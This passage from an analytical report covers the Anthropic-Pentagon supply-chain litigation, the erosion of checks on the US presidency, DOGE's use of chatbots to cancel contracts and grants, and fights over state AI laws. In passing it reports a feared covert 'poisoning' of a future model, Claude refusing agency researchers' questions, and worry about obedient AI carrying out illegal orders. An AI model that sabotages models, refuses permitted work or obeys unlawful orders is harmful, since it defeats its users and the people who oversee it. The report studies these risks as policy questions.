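Lin's most important finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. She relied largely on officials' own words, including Michael's assessment that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. But no one had called the limits a danger in the two years they had been in place, and officials first raised a designation after newspapers had reported the dispute. When Lin asked whether the government could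 cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

Lin also found a violation of due process, because the government penalized Anthropic without first giving it a chance to respond. A hearing would have let Anthropic answer Michael's claim that it could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic later gave undisputed evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version first. The government then dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. It conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other company's opaque AI model.

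Section 3252, the law Lin considered, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier when an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. She held that it covers hidden sabotage, not open disagreement about contract terms. The law also requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered, and Hegseth had not done so. Under the Pentagon's rules, its intelligence under secretary should assess the risk, but Michael assessed it while he was still negotiating with Anthropic.

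The government's lawyers conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to impose the most extreme part of the ban, his order forbidding military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. He had still not withdrawn the order by August.

Although Anthropic won on other points, Lin rejected its argument that Trump had violated the separation of powers. She also left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and buy from another supplier.

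### Why the Washington court ruled for it

In April, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Hegseth's other designation, which rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But they gave more weight to the danger of "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI during the war with Iran, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

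On 25 September the court upheld the designation by a vote of two to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The two courts considered nearly the same facts and disagreed about most of them.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
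|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Whose actions can create a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's speech | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| The missing chance to respond | Violated due process | Harmless error |
| Status in late 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

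The different wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement. FASCSA covers the risk that any person may sabotage, add unwanted functions to, or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority read "manipulate" to include simply operating or controlling something, so the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Henderson thought FASCSA required malicious intent too, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

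The majority reasonably worried that a model Anthropic had trained to refuse certain tasks might refuse something similar in combat, and that soldiers could die as a result, whatever Anthropic intended. Judges are also poorly placed to second-guess a military risk assessment during a war.

The evidence for that worry was thin, however. Steptoe, a law firm, says the court relied on an occasion when Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The agency appears to be the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The court also cited an objection by Anthropic to a possible military operation. Lin gives a much milder account of what is probably the same episode, in which an Anthropic executive talking to another supplier questioned a use of Claude, and Amodei then told the Pentagon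 that the company had no objection.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the judges thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, which is true of every company that sells AI models. If that is enough, a defence secretary could exclude almost any AI supplier that imposes terms he dislikes. Anthropic says the ruling gives him "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic is hardly neutral, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* also says the decision could turn a law associated with hostile suppliers into a tool against American companies whose restrictions obstruct the government.

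### Did agencies and contractors obey?

The government seems to have obeyed the California court. It appealed the preliminary injunction in April but did not ask for an emergency suspension, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal. Anthropic still had its federal contracts in August. By then, news outlets had reported that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, were using the company's newer Mythos model. Lin thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

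The Pentagon meanwhile used FASCSA to do part of what Lin had forbidden under the other law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* says the Pentagon asked contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products, and gave itself until 30 September to end all its work involving the company. Contractors have to remove Claude only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. The restriction covers only their work for the Pentagon, so it is far narrower than the one in Hegseth's post.

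The armed forces were still using Claude in the war with Iran after the contract talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This may not have breached the ban, which allowed six months to phase Claude out. In an interview on 20 November, Michael said the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities" and that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk.

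The dispute has not been settled. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). No decision had been reported by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample.

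Anthropic has survived the ban so far. In March, more than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the designation, and it estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Yet its shares began trading in November after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Lin had suspended most of the original ban within a month, so the sale does not show that the ban was harmless. A smaller company, or one that had to wait until August for a ruling, might not have coped.

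### What did rival companies accept?

OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government banned Anthropic, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Hegseth had already told Amodei that other suppliers had "never raised" Anthropic's concerns. His January order applies to every Pentagon contract for AI services, so Google and xAI, which also had agreements from 2025, would face the same "any lawful use" clause in a new contract.

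It is less clear whether OpenAI accepted that clause without conditions. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was describing a competitor that had just taken his customer, so his opinion is weak evidence without the contract. Lin's order does not quote the contract's terms.

Knowing OpenAI's terms with the Pentagon would help explain the government's motives. If OpenAI got enforceable bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon objected to Anthropic rather than to the limits. If the safety layer is only a technical feature that officials can override, OpenAI gave the Pentagon what Anthropic had refused.

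Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for certain work also does little to keep AI out of that work if the Pentagon can buy a similar model elsewhere. The limits would have been much more effective if all the leading companies had insisted on them, but then a few executives really would have been setting military policy.

### Punishment, restraint or a private veto?

The government seems to have punished a company that tried to limit coercive uses of AI. The best evidence is the breadth of the ban. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Notice & Comment, a legal blog, points out that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement. If the government had only wanted a more flexible model, it would have had no reason to stop the Treasury from using Claude, let alone order a boycott that its own lawyers could not defend.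 The D.C. Circuit's majority did not find retaliation, but it was judging the narrower designation under FASCSA.

None of this proves that officials were planning mass surveillance or wanted AI that would obey illegal orders. They demanded only lawful uses, and they may just have resented a supplier setting conditions. The view that the Pentagon was punishing a critic would be stronger if the Pentagon accepted the same two limits from a friendlier company or gave another critic the same designation. It would be weaker if the Pentagon treated a company that refused quietly the same way.

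The dispute is also evidence that courts can still restrain the president. Within weeks, Lin stopped a ban that he had personally ordered, and his agencies complied. But she did not stop the Pentagon from excluding Anthropic, because Hegseth had a second law to use. As the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer put it, "the government only had to win once". The appointing president's party does not fully explain how the judges split. Joe Biden appointed Lin and Trump appointed both judges in the D.C. majority, but a Republican president also appointed Henderson, who dissented.

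If the full D.C. Circuit ruled against the designation and the Pentagon then let contractors use Claude again, that would be much better evidence of restraint. But the Pentagon could evade such a ruling without openly defying it. Lin warned that it could enforce Hegseth's boycott by "quietly declining" to give future contracts to companies that ignored the boycott, which would be very difficult to prove.

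Hegseth believed that "unelected tech executives" were trying to seize a veto over the armed forces. The concern has some basis, because no army would want to depend on phoning a supplier during an operation. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

But Anthropic could not physically stop the Pentagon from doing anything, and the Pentagon had other suppliers. Writing for a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) defends the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* but accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a product the armed forces depend on. His objection is much stronger if they cannot replace the product.

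Michael's interview suggests that Claude is replaceable, at least for combat, although he had a strong incentive to say so. He also complained that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management, restrictions that go well beyond the two exclusions Lin describes. He may have meant the stricter commercial terms that apply to some contractors.

The fear that a private company could veto government decisions would be more justified if the Pentagon turned out to have no adequate substitute for Anthropic, or if a supplier withdrew its model to stop a lawful operation. It would also be more justified if Congress passed a law on military AI and surveillance and Anthropic used its market position to keep the government from doing what the law allowed. Congress had set no such rules when Hegseth made his demand, so he and Anthropic's chief executive were left to argue over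 limits that Congress could have set.

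## Did checks on executive power weaken, and did AI play a part?

Anthropic could take the Pentagon to court because federal judges hold office for life and the president cannot dismiss them. Many other officials who used to restrain presidents lost their jobs or their protection from dismissal in 2025 and 2026. Expert ratings of American democracy fell over the same period, largely because Congress did much less to supervise the president. AI had little to do with these changes. Its clearest role was at DOGE, Musk's cost-cutting office, where staff used chatbots to help choose which contracts and grants to cancel. In November 2026 voters gave the opposition control of both chambers of Congress.

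### What changed in Washington

On 1 July 2024 the Supreme Court ruled, by six votes to three, that presidents have broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. Prosecutors had charged Trump over his attempts to stay in power after he lost the 2020 election. Under the ruling, prosecutors can never charge a president for using his core constitutional powers, such as granting pardons or dismissing officials. A president is also immune for other official acts unless prosecutors can show that the case would not interfere with the work of the executive branch, but he has no immunity for private acts.

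Chief Justice John Roberts argued that presidents would govern timidly if they feared prosecution by their successors. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented, thought the ruling would protect a president who ordered the navy's special forces to kill a rival, or who organised a military coup. Roberts called such examples fear-mongering.

The immunity covers only the president, so an officer who carried out an illegal order could still go to prison unless the president pardoned him. That risk gives officers a reason to refuse. It would not deter an obedient AI system, so the ruling would be more dangerous if a president could use AI instead of people to carry out illegal orders.

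Trump also removed inspectors general, who audit federal departments and investigate fraud and abuse. In January 2025 he dismissed them at at least 17 agencies, according to V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026*, an annual survey by a research institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. A 2022 law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. That September Judge Ana Reyes found that he had broken the law, but she declined to reinstate the inspectors because he could give notice and dismiss them again.

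In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), leaving two Republicans. By law, a president could dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Trump accused the two of none of these. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, won in a lower court that relied on a 1935 Supreme Court precedent, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

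The Supreme Court overturned most of that precedent on 29 June 2026, again by six votes to three. As National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) explains, Congress may now protect an agency's leaders from dismissal only if the agency "exercises no part of the executive power". The ruling could affect dozens of agencies that oversee labour relations, consumer safety and finance, although Business Report's *Supreme Court redefines presidential authority over independent agencies* notes that the Federal Reserve may be an exception. The ruling matters for AI companies because the president can now dismiss the commissioners of the FTC, one of their regulators, at will.

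The civil service also shrank. V-Dem cites estimates that more than 300,000 federal employees left in 2025, roughly one in eight. Many accepted an offer of several months' pay to resign, and some would have retired anyway. The administration also proposed making it easier to fire people in about 50,000 of the remaining posts, and it removed senior officials it considered disloyal from the Pentagon, the Justice Department and the FBI.

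Congress could have resisted the Trump administration more than it did. *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), a yearly assessment by the American democracy group Freedom House, describes how the administration withheld money that Congress had approved and spent money it had not approved. In August 2025 Trump cancelled billions of dollars in foreign aid on his own authority, using a method no president had tried for about 50 years. The Supreme Court let him go ahead without deciding whether the cancellation was legal. The Republican majority in Congress frequently resisted Democrats' demands for more oversight.

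### Should officials answer to the president?

Supporters of these changes argue that they make government more democratic. Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026), an article hostile to the ruling, quotes Roberts's view that such officials "exercise the president’s power, not their own, and thus must be responsible to him". Voters can replace a president but not an FTC commissioner, whose seven-year term may outlast that of the president who made the appointment. Career officials may also delay or obstruct policy changes that a president campaigned on.

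Anyone who worries about concentrated power has reason to take this argument seriously, because an agency that nobody can control also has unchecked power. The argument is strongest for officials who make policy and much weaker for inspectors general, who mainly report what they find, and whose reports help voters and Congress judge the president.

Elections are also a limited way to hold a president to account. The constitution bars Trump from being elected to a third term, so voters can punish him only through his party. Sotomayor objected that Congress had limited dismissals for generations with presidents' agreement, and that the Court was giving the president "a power unknown even to the English Crown".

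### How far did the ratings fall?

Four organisations' ratings of American democracy fell in 2025. Pew Research Center has collected three of them, including one by the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research company. The fourth comes from Bright Line Watch, a project run by American political scientists.

| Rating | Scale | 2024 | 2025 | Who sets the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, Liberal Democracy Index | 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.57 | Usually five or more country experts for each indicator |
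| Freedom House | 0 to 100 | 84 | 81 | Outside analysts, advisers and staff, by consensus |
| EIU | 0 to 10 | 7.85 | 7.65 | Mostly its own analysts |
| Bright Line Watch | 0 to 100 | 67 in November | 58 at the end of the year | Average of several hundred political scientists |

V-Dem's score fell by 24%, Bright Line Watch's by about 13%, and the other two by less than 4%. The declines differ partly because the four scores measure different things. V-Dem's index gives a lot of weight to limits on the executive, where most of the damage occurred. Freedom House adds up points for 25 questions, many about matters that changed little, such as whether the last elections were fair. It gave the US full marks for electing its president and Congress, but two points out of four on whether elected leaders determine policy.

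V-Dem's index of legislative constraints on the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year, reaching its lowest level in over a century. Its index for the courts fell less, from 0.90 to 0.84. Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all on minor matters.

V-Dem calculates that the overall fall was the largest in one year in American history. Of more than 25,000 yearly scores for all countries since 1789, only 36 were down by more from the previous year. The true 2025 score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.62, but even 0.62 is far below the 2024 score. The index might have fallen further if V-Dem had rescored elections in 2025, but it does that only in election years.

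V-Dem's written report is less careful than its data. For example, it says the administration filed impeachment resolutions against judges, which only members of the House of Representatives can do. But the scores come from the experts' separate answers, so a mistake in the text does not make them wrong.

More recent ratings are mixed. In Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), 568 political scientists gave the US an average rating of 60 in July 2026. The rating had fallen between November 2024 and April 2025, when it reached its low of 53, and has since regained half of that loss. The same experts have rated Mexico at 60, Poland at 63 and Canada at 88. Asked to describe the American system, 55% chose free and fair elections with moderate checks on power, and 41% chose unfair elections with weak checks.

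A September study by an international democracy institute in Stockholm found declines in nearly half of its 30 indicators for the US, according to WYSO's *State of U.S. democracy reaches new low, report finds* (2026). Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026), launched in November, rates government accountability and media freedom as matters of "serious concern".

The timing of the decline makes AI an unlikely cause of most of it, though none of these ratings measures AI's influence. Freedom House's score for the US fell from 93 in 2005 to 81 in 2025, and ten of those twelve points were lost by 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

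### Are the experts too pessimistic?

Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, challenged the evidence for a worldwide decline in democracy. Most of that evidence relied on expert judgment, so the two political scientists looked at indicators that need less judgment, such as how often governments lose elections. They found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. The difference could mean that experts had become gloomier, perhaps after years of alarming news, and scored the same conduct more harshly. It could also mean that leaders had switched to subtler methods that election results do not reveal. Little and Meng could not rule out this second explanation but thought the existing evidence did not justify believing it.

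*Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* tested for bias using Bright Line Watch's own surveys. It found that experts who answered the surveys often, had scored countries for V-Dem, or were outspoken on Twitter were no more pessimistic than the others. This eases the concern about the most outspoken experts, but the test would not detect pessimism that nearly all experts shared, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not test Little and Meng's hypothesis directly. Other defenders of expert ratings reply that apparently objective indicators also depend on judgment, such as deciding which elections count as competitive.

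Bright Line Watch gives the sceptics some support, because it adjusts its experts' predictions about the midterms for a "record of excess pessimism". Predicting abuses is different from scoring what has already happened, but experts who overestimate future abuses might also judge present ones too harshly.

UCLA School of Law reported in May 2026 that federal judges, leading lawyers and law professors it surveyed thought the rule of law was at its lowest level in at least a decade. This was the first such survey, so the comparison presumably relies on respondents' memories, which can be unreliable. Bright Line Watch found, for example, that Democrats now rate democracy in Trump's first term higher than Democrats did at the time.

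However, anyone can verify what happened in the US in 2025 without relying on expert opinion. Trump dismissed the inspectors general, the Supreme Court let him dismiss regulators, and he withheld money Congress had approved. Expert judgment matters mostly for deciding how serious this was. The events would barely change the indicators Little and Meng prefer, because Americans continued to hold competitive elections. So those indicators can show a healthy democracy while expert ratings show a badly weakened one, and both can be right if presidents face fewer limits between elections but can still lose them.

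### What did DOGE do with AI?

Trump set up DOGE on his first day back in office and told agencies to open their unclassified records and computer systems to it. Within weeks its staff had access to federal personnel files, the Treasury's payment systems and Social Security records, which cover nearly everyone in the country.

Judges in New York and Maryland blocked some of this access, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court let DOGE use the Social Security data while the lawsuit continued. In January 2026 the Justice Department admitted in court that DOGE staff had shared some of the data through an outside server that the Social Security Administration had not approved. One staff member had also signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in some states, although the department had not found that the group received any data.

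These disputes were about who could see personal information. The evidence about AI is narrower, and the best of it concerns two agencies.

At the Department of Veterans Affairs, an engineer named Sahil Lavingia wrote a program that used an OpenAI model to identify contracts the department could do without. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and reported on it in June 2025. The model processed only the first few pages of each contract and sometimes generated a false value, so some small contracts appeared to be worth $34 million. It marked more than 2,000 contracts for possible cancellation, and ProPublica identified at least two dozen that the department had since cancelled. Lavingia said he had expected staff to check the results.

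The other agency is the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds research, museums and libraries. Evidence from a lawsuit shows that DOGE staff gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked it to say, in at most 120 characters, whether each one related to diversity, equity and inclusion. The endowment cancelled more than 1,400 grants in April 2025, some of them after this check. That July a federal judge suspended the cancellation of grants to members of the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, ruling that the government had probably violated their freedom of speech.

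Other reports are harder to verify. In July 2025 the Washington Post obtained an internal presentation about an AI tool meant to help eliminate half of all federal regulations. According to the presentation, the housing department had already used the tool on more than 1,000 sections of its rules, but this does not show that it repealed any of them. In April 2025 Reuters reported, from unnamed sources, that DOGE was using AI to look for hostility to Trump or Musk in messages at the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency replied that it was not using AI to make personnel decisions with DOGE, which does not address whether DOGE was using AI to search messages.

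DOGE did not need AI for its largest cuts, which officials made by dismissing recent recruits in bulk, closing offices and paying people to leave. Even for the humanities grants, people had already made the political decision to cancel them, and a keyword search would have found many of the same projects as the AI did.

But both cases resemble Forethought's concern about AI replacing officials who might object. Chatbots let a few newcomers do a crude version of the work within days, whereas career staff could have delayed or disputed it. The models were not secretly loyal to anyone, and judges could still review the results. A government with fewer employees, more combined data and far better AI could use the same approach for decisions that are much harder to reverse.

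Federal personnel chief Scott Kupor told Reuters that by November 2025, eight months before DOGE was due to end, it no longer existed as a central organisation. Some of its staff had moved to other government jobs. DOGE shows that a president can quickly give a small team extraordinary access, but the team did not entrench itself.

### Attempts to block state AI laws

One dispute over states' powers was directly about AI. The House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025. Many Republicans objected to the ban, including governors who wanted to protect children or musicians in their states. Supporters tried to add a similar measure to a defence bill later that year, but failed.

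In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal money for broadband. The order left room for state rules on some subjects, including child safety. A president cannot repeal a state law by himself, so companies still had to obey each one unless Congress or a court overrode it.

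Supporters of a single national system reasonably argue that fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow, especially for small companies, and that one large state could end up setting policy for the whole country. If Congress replaced the state laws with a strong national one, the companies might face tighter limits than before. But blocking the state laws without replacing them would remove a check.

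States continued to pass laws anyway. California already had SB 53, a safety law for leading AI developers, and New York passed another, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Illinois added SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster analysed in July 2026 in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. These laws restrain companies more than presidents. They also mean a company cannot escape regulation by winning over one administration, because state attorneys general answer to different voters.

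### Which checks worked?

Courts stopped many of the Trump administration's measures. Judges permanently blocked Trump's order requiring voters to prove their citizenship, although the government appealed. Four judges ruled against his orders punishing law firms that had represented his opponents, and Judge Lin blocked most of the ban on Anthropic. Freedom House reports that many of the hundreds of lawsuits against the administration succeeded in lower courts, but that the Supreme Court often let its measures continue until a final ruling. Winning two years later may do little to help an official who has already lost her job or an agency that has already closed.

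Trump could also obey a ruling and get much of what he wanted under another law. After the Supreme Court ruled against his tariffs in February 2026, he used a different law to impose a new 10% tariff. Hegseth similarly used a second statute to keep Claude out of Pentagon contracts. V-Dem also records cases where the administration refused to follow court orders, and its experts lowered their scores for the administration's compliance with judges.

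On 30 September 2026 an official confirmed to Reuters that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. OpenAI's president had signed Trump's Accord the day before, so the companies' good relations with the White House evidently did not shield them from regulators. But the inquiry cannot restrain Trump. Since the Slaughter ruling, he can dismiss a commissioner for pursuing a company he likes or for refusing to pursue one he dislikes. The commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a deputy on Trump's AI task force.

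The midterm elections on 3 November were the most important check. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Democrats won seven Senate seats from Republicans, giving them at least 54, and about 255 House seats by an early Associated Press estimate. Trump had filed lawsuits over voting in Alaska and California and warned that noncitizens would vote in large numbers, but AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* reports that he said afterwards he would accept the results. His party lost both chambers even though it had redrawn congressional districts in several states to win more seats, which shows that he had not escaped all control.

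From January 2027 Democrats can hold hearings, demand documents, refuse funds and reject Trump's nominees for senior posts. AP names Hegseth and Musk among the possible targets of their investigations, so Congress may soon examine the treatment of Anthropic and what DOGE did with people's data. Trump has promised to veto their bills, and they are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. They would also need 67 votes in the Senate to remove him from office. CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates* (2026) reports that Trump has ordered the Justice Department to investigate impeachment threats. If his officials ignore a subpoena, Congress will have to rely on that department to prosecute them, or on a lawsuit that could outlast his term.

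## Which of these events are specific to AI?

Most of the disputes of 2024 to 2026 have counterparts from before AI existed. Presidents and Congress have long fought over subpoenas, and companies have given money to politicians, asked for public land and quarrelled with defence ministries for well over a century. An event that would have happened without AI is poor evidence of how AI will affect the distribution of power. But even an ordinary contract can matter if it gives a leader machines that do the work of soldiers or officials.

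### Three tests

Three questions help to separate ordinary politics from something that only AI could bring about:

1. Would the event have happened if the industry were oil, railways or telecoms? If so, the usual motives of companies and politicians are enough to explain it.
2. Does it reduce a leader's need for human cooperation? Earlier inventions, from the machine gun to the office computer, let rulers manage with fewer people. Advanced AI might let them manage with almost none.
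3. Would its effect outlast an election or a change in the market? Extreme power concentration has to be entrenched, so an advantage that vanishes when a president leaves office or investors lose confidence falls well short of it.

Counting how many tests an event passes would be misleading. The Supreme Court's ruling on dismissals may last for decades but has no particular connection with AI, while an army could buy its first robot soldiers through its ordinary purchasing office. The question about human cooperation matters most, because oil and railways could never remove the need for it.

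| Event | Would it have happened in oil, railways or telecoms? | Does it reduce a leader's need for people? | Would its effect outlast an election or a change in the market? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign money | Yes | No | Only if it bought a lasting law |
| OpenAI's restructuring | Partly | Not directly | Yes |
| Stargate | Yes | Not yet | The sites would, but the chips lose value quickly |
| Gulf deals | Mostly | Possibly, for Gulf rulers | Partly |
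| DOGE | Mostly | Slightly | The office did not last, but some of its cuts may |
| Anthropic dispute | Partly | Not yet, but it was about uses that would | The court ruling might |

Of the six events, campaign spending is the least specific to AI. The Leading the Future network copied its method from the cryptocurrency industry, and its advertisements still have to persuade voters. Its aim of stopping states from making their own AI rules was more distinctive. A ten-year ban on such rules could have outlasted two presidential elections, but the Senate voted almost unanimously to remove it from Trump's bill.

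OpenAI's investors wanted ordinary shares without a cap on profits, as investors in any industry would have. But an oil company would not have been controlled by a charity. OpenAI's founders chose that structure because they expected AGI to be unusually powerful. The restructuring did not replace workers or soldiers with machines, but it did affect who can say no to OpenAI's executives. Its effects should last, because no election will bring back the profit cap and the foundation's special shares do not expire.

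Railways are the closest parallel to Stargate. In the nineteenth century Congress gave railway companies large grants of public land, and investors put in so much money that the market crashed repeatedly. Unlike railways, data centres could eventually house an AI workforce, but the models of late 2026 were not ready to replace most employees. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a test of six models on real tasks from Epoch's office. The six included the two that led Epoch's index in November, and none met its standard for an employee.

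A fall in the market could also weaken the owners of data centres. Fortune (2026) cites a 2024 warning by Susan Ariel Aaronson that AI could become the "new steel" if governments built too much capacity. A glut would let customers rent computing cheaply but hurt the companies that had borrowed to build.

The US has sold advanced weapons to Gulf monarchies for decades, often with conditions on their use, so the chip deals follow an old pattern. But a fighter jet needs a trained pilot who is willing to fly it, while AI chips might let Gulf rulers govern with fewer police analysts and officials. A future American president could stop new shipments, but the rulers face no election that might change how they use the chips they already have.

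A government cost-cutting office with only ordinary software could have made most of DOGE's cuts. But DOGE was the only one of the six events in which officials used AI in place of career staff. The work was poor, and AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* cites reporting that DOGE failed to reach its stated goals. The office did not last, but a later government cannot easily rehire thousands of experienced people or recall data that has left an agency's systems.

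Governments have been accused of punishing uncooperative suppliers before. In the early 2000s the telephone company Qwest refused to give the National Security Agency its customers' call records without court approval, and its former chief executive later claimed that the government withheld contracts in response. The Anthropic dispute differs because both uses that Anthropic refused, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, could let a government rely on far fewer people.

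The dispute did not itself put any such system into use. A new defence secretary could also withdraw the designation, but later secretaries could still rely on the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of the law unless judges or Congress change it. None of the six events clearly passes all three tests, though this one comes closest.

### An oligarchy older than AI

Many economists would explain most of these events without giving AI a special role. Paul Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, describes AI as a shock to a country that a few very rich people already dominated. He thinks AI's harms would very probably have been limited if it had arrived in the America of the 1950s or 1960s, when taxes were strongly progressive and the government enforced antitrust law vigorously.

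Wealth at the top is more concentrated today than in the Gilded Age, the late nineteenth-century era of railway and oil fortunes. Krugman considers this concentration both a cause and an effect of policies that favour the rich, such as low taxes on capital and weak protection for workers. In *Will our Hyper-Gilded Age Usher in Genuine Populism?*, he dates the rapid rise in inequality to Ronald Reagan's presidency and notes that observers were already comparing it with the Gilded Age by the late 1980s, more than 30 years before ChatGPT.

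Mordecai Kurz, an emeritus professor of economics at Stanford, argues in *How Capitalism Became a Threat to Democracy* (Kurz, 2024) that a technological lead can turn into political power. In his account, a company with better technology gains market power and so earns monopoly profits. Once its position looks secure, potential rivals prefer to cooperate with it, so new inventions no longer restore competition and the same few companies accumulate political as well as economic power. He published this in March 2024, before nearly all the events that writers now cite, and Texas Public Radio (2026) describes his books as an account of technology monopolies in general.

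The economist Wim Naudé puts the start of the process even earlier. He argues that the US became a plutocracy, a country governed by the rich, over much of the past century. He cites research from 2009 that estimated the wealthiest Americans had thousands of times more political power than the average citizen.

If these economists are right, the tax breaks and friendly appointments of 2025 would have gone to whichever industry was richest, and that happened to be technology. In *Robber barons are back. Here's what we should do about it*, Hoffman (2026) writes that seven companies, including Apple, Amazon and Nvidia, together make up more than a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Most of the seven were already very large before the generative AI boom.

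Krugman expects existing inequality to make AI's effects worse, unless those effects provoke a reaction against the oligarchy. An old problem can still be dangerous, because a long decline could leave the country with few defences when a new threat arrives. His argument mainly limits what the events can show about AI. For example, a billionaire's influence over a tax bill is evidence of American oligarchy whether or not he made his money from AI.

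### AI's leaders compared with Ford and Rockefeller

The Economist's *Could AI’s leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* compares AI's leaders with earlier tycoons. It picks the five most important people in each of 11 waves of technology in the US over 150 years. It scores them on personal wealth, how firmly they controlled their companies, and the companies' peak revenue, workforce and market value, adjusted for the size of the economy or population at the time.

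Henry Ford ranks first. His fortune was well over 1% of American GDP, his company employed about 0.15% of the population in 1925, and his family owned all of it after 1919. John D. Rockefeller was richer, at about 1.5% of GDP, but employed far fewer people. Jeff Bezos ranks fourth and Elon Musk eighth, though Musk owes his place more to cars and rockets than to AI. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI work, rank in the bottom half. Their laboratories employ few people, and none of the three controls his company as Ford did.

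The Economist admits that its data on early tycoons are poor and its scores for corporate control are subjective. It also notes that AI is at an early stage. The comparison is from April 2026, months before Anthropic's record share sale, so Amodei might rank higher now.

The ranking has a more serious flaw as a measure of extreme power concentration. It treats a large workforce as a source of power, which it was in Ford's day, but a large workforce can also constrain its employer. In 1941 a strike forced Ford to recognise his workers' union. An executive whose company ran on AI would score low on employment but have far less to fear from strikes. The small staffs that lower Altman and Amodei in the ranking may therefore be a warning sign of extreme power concentration.

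Musk's role in government has a clear precedent in Andrew Mellon, who served as treasury secretary while running one of America's largest industrial empires. The government's reliance on SpaceX resembles its reliance on J. Pierpont Morgan, who acted as the country's central bank during the financial panic of 1907. Nineteenth-century tycoons had more freedom than today's, but the government later limited their power. The Supreme Court broke up Rockefeller's Standard Oil in 1911, and Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913, partly so that the government would never again have to rely on a banker like Morgan.

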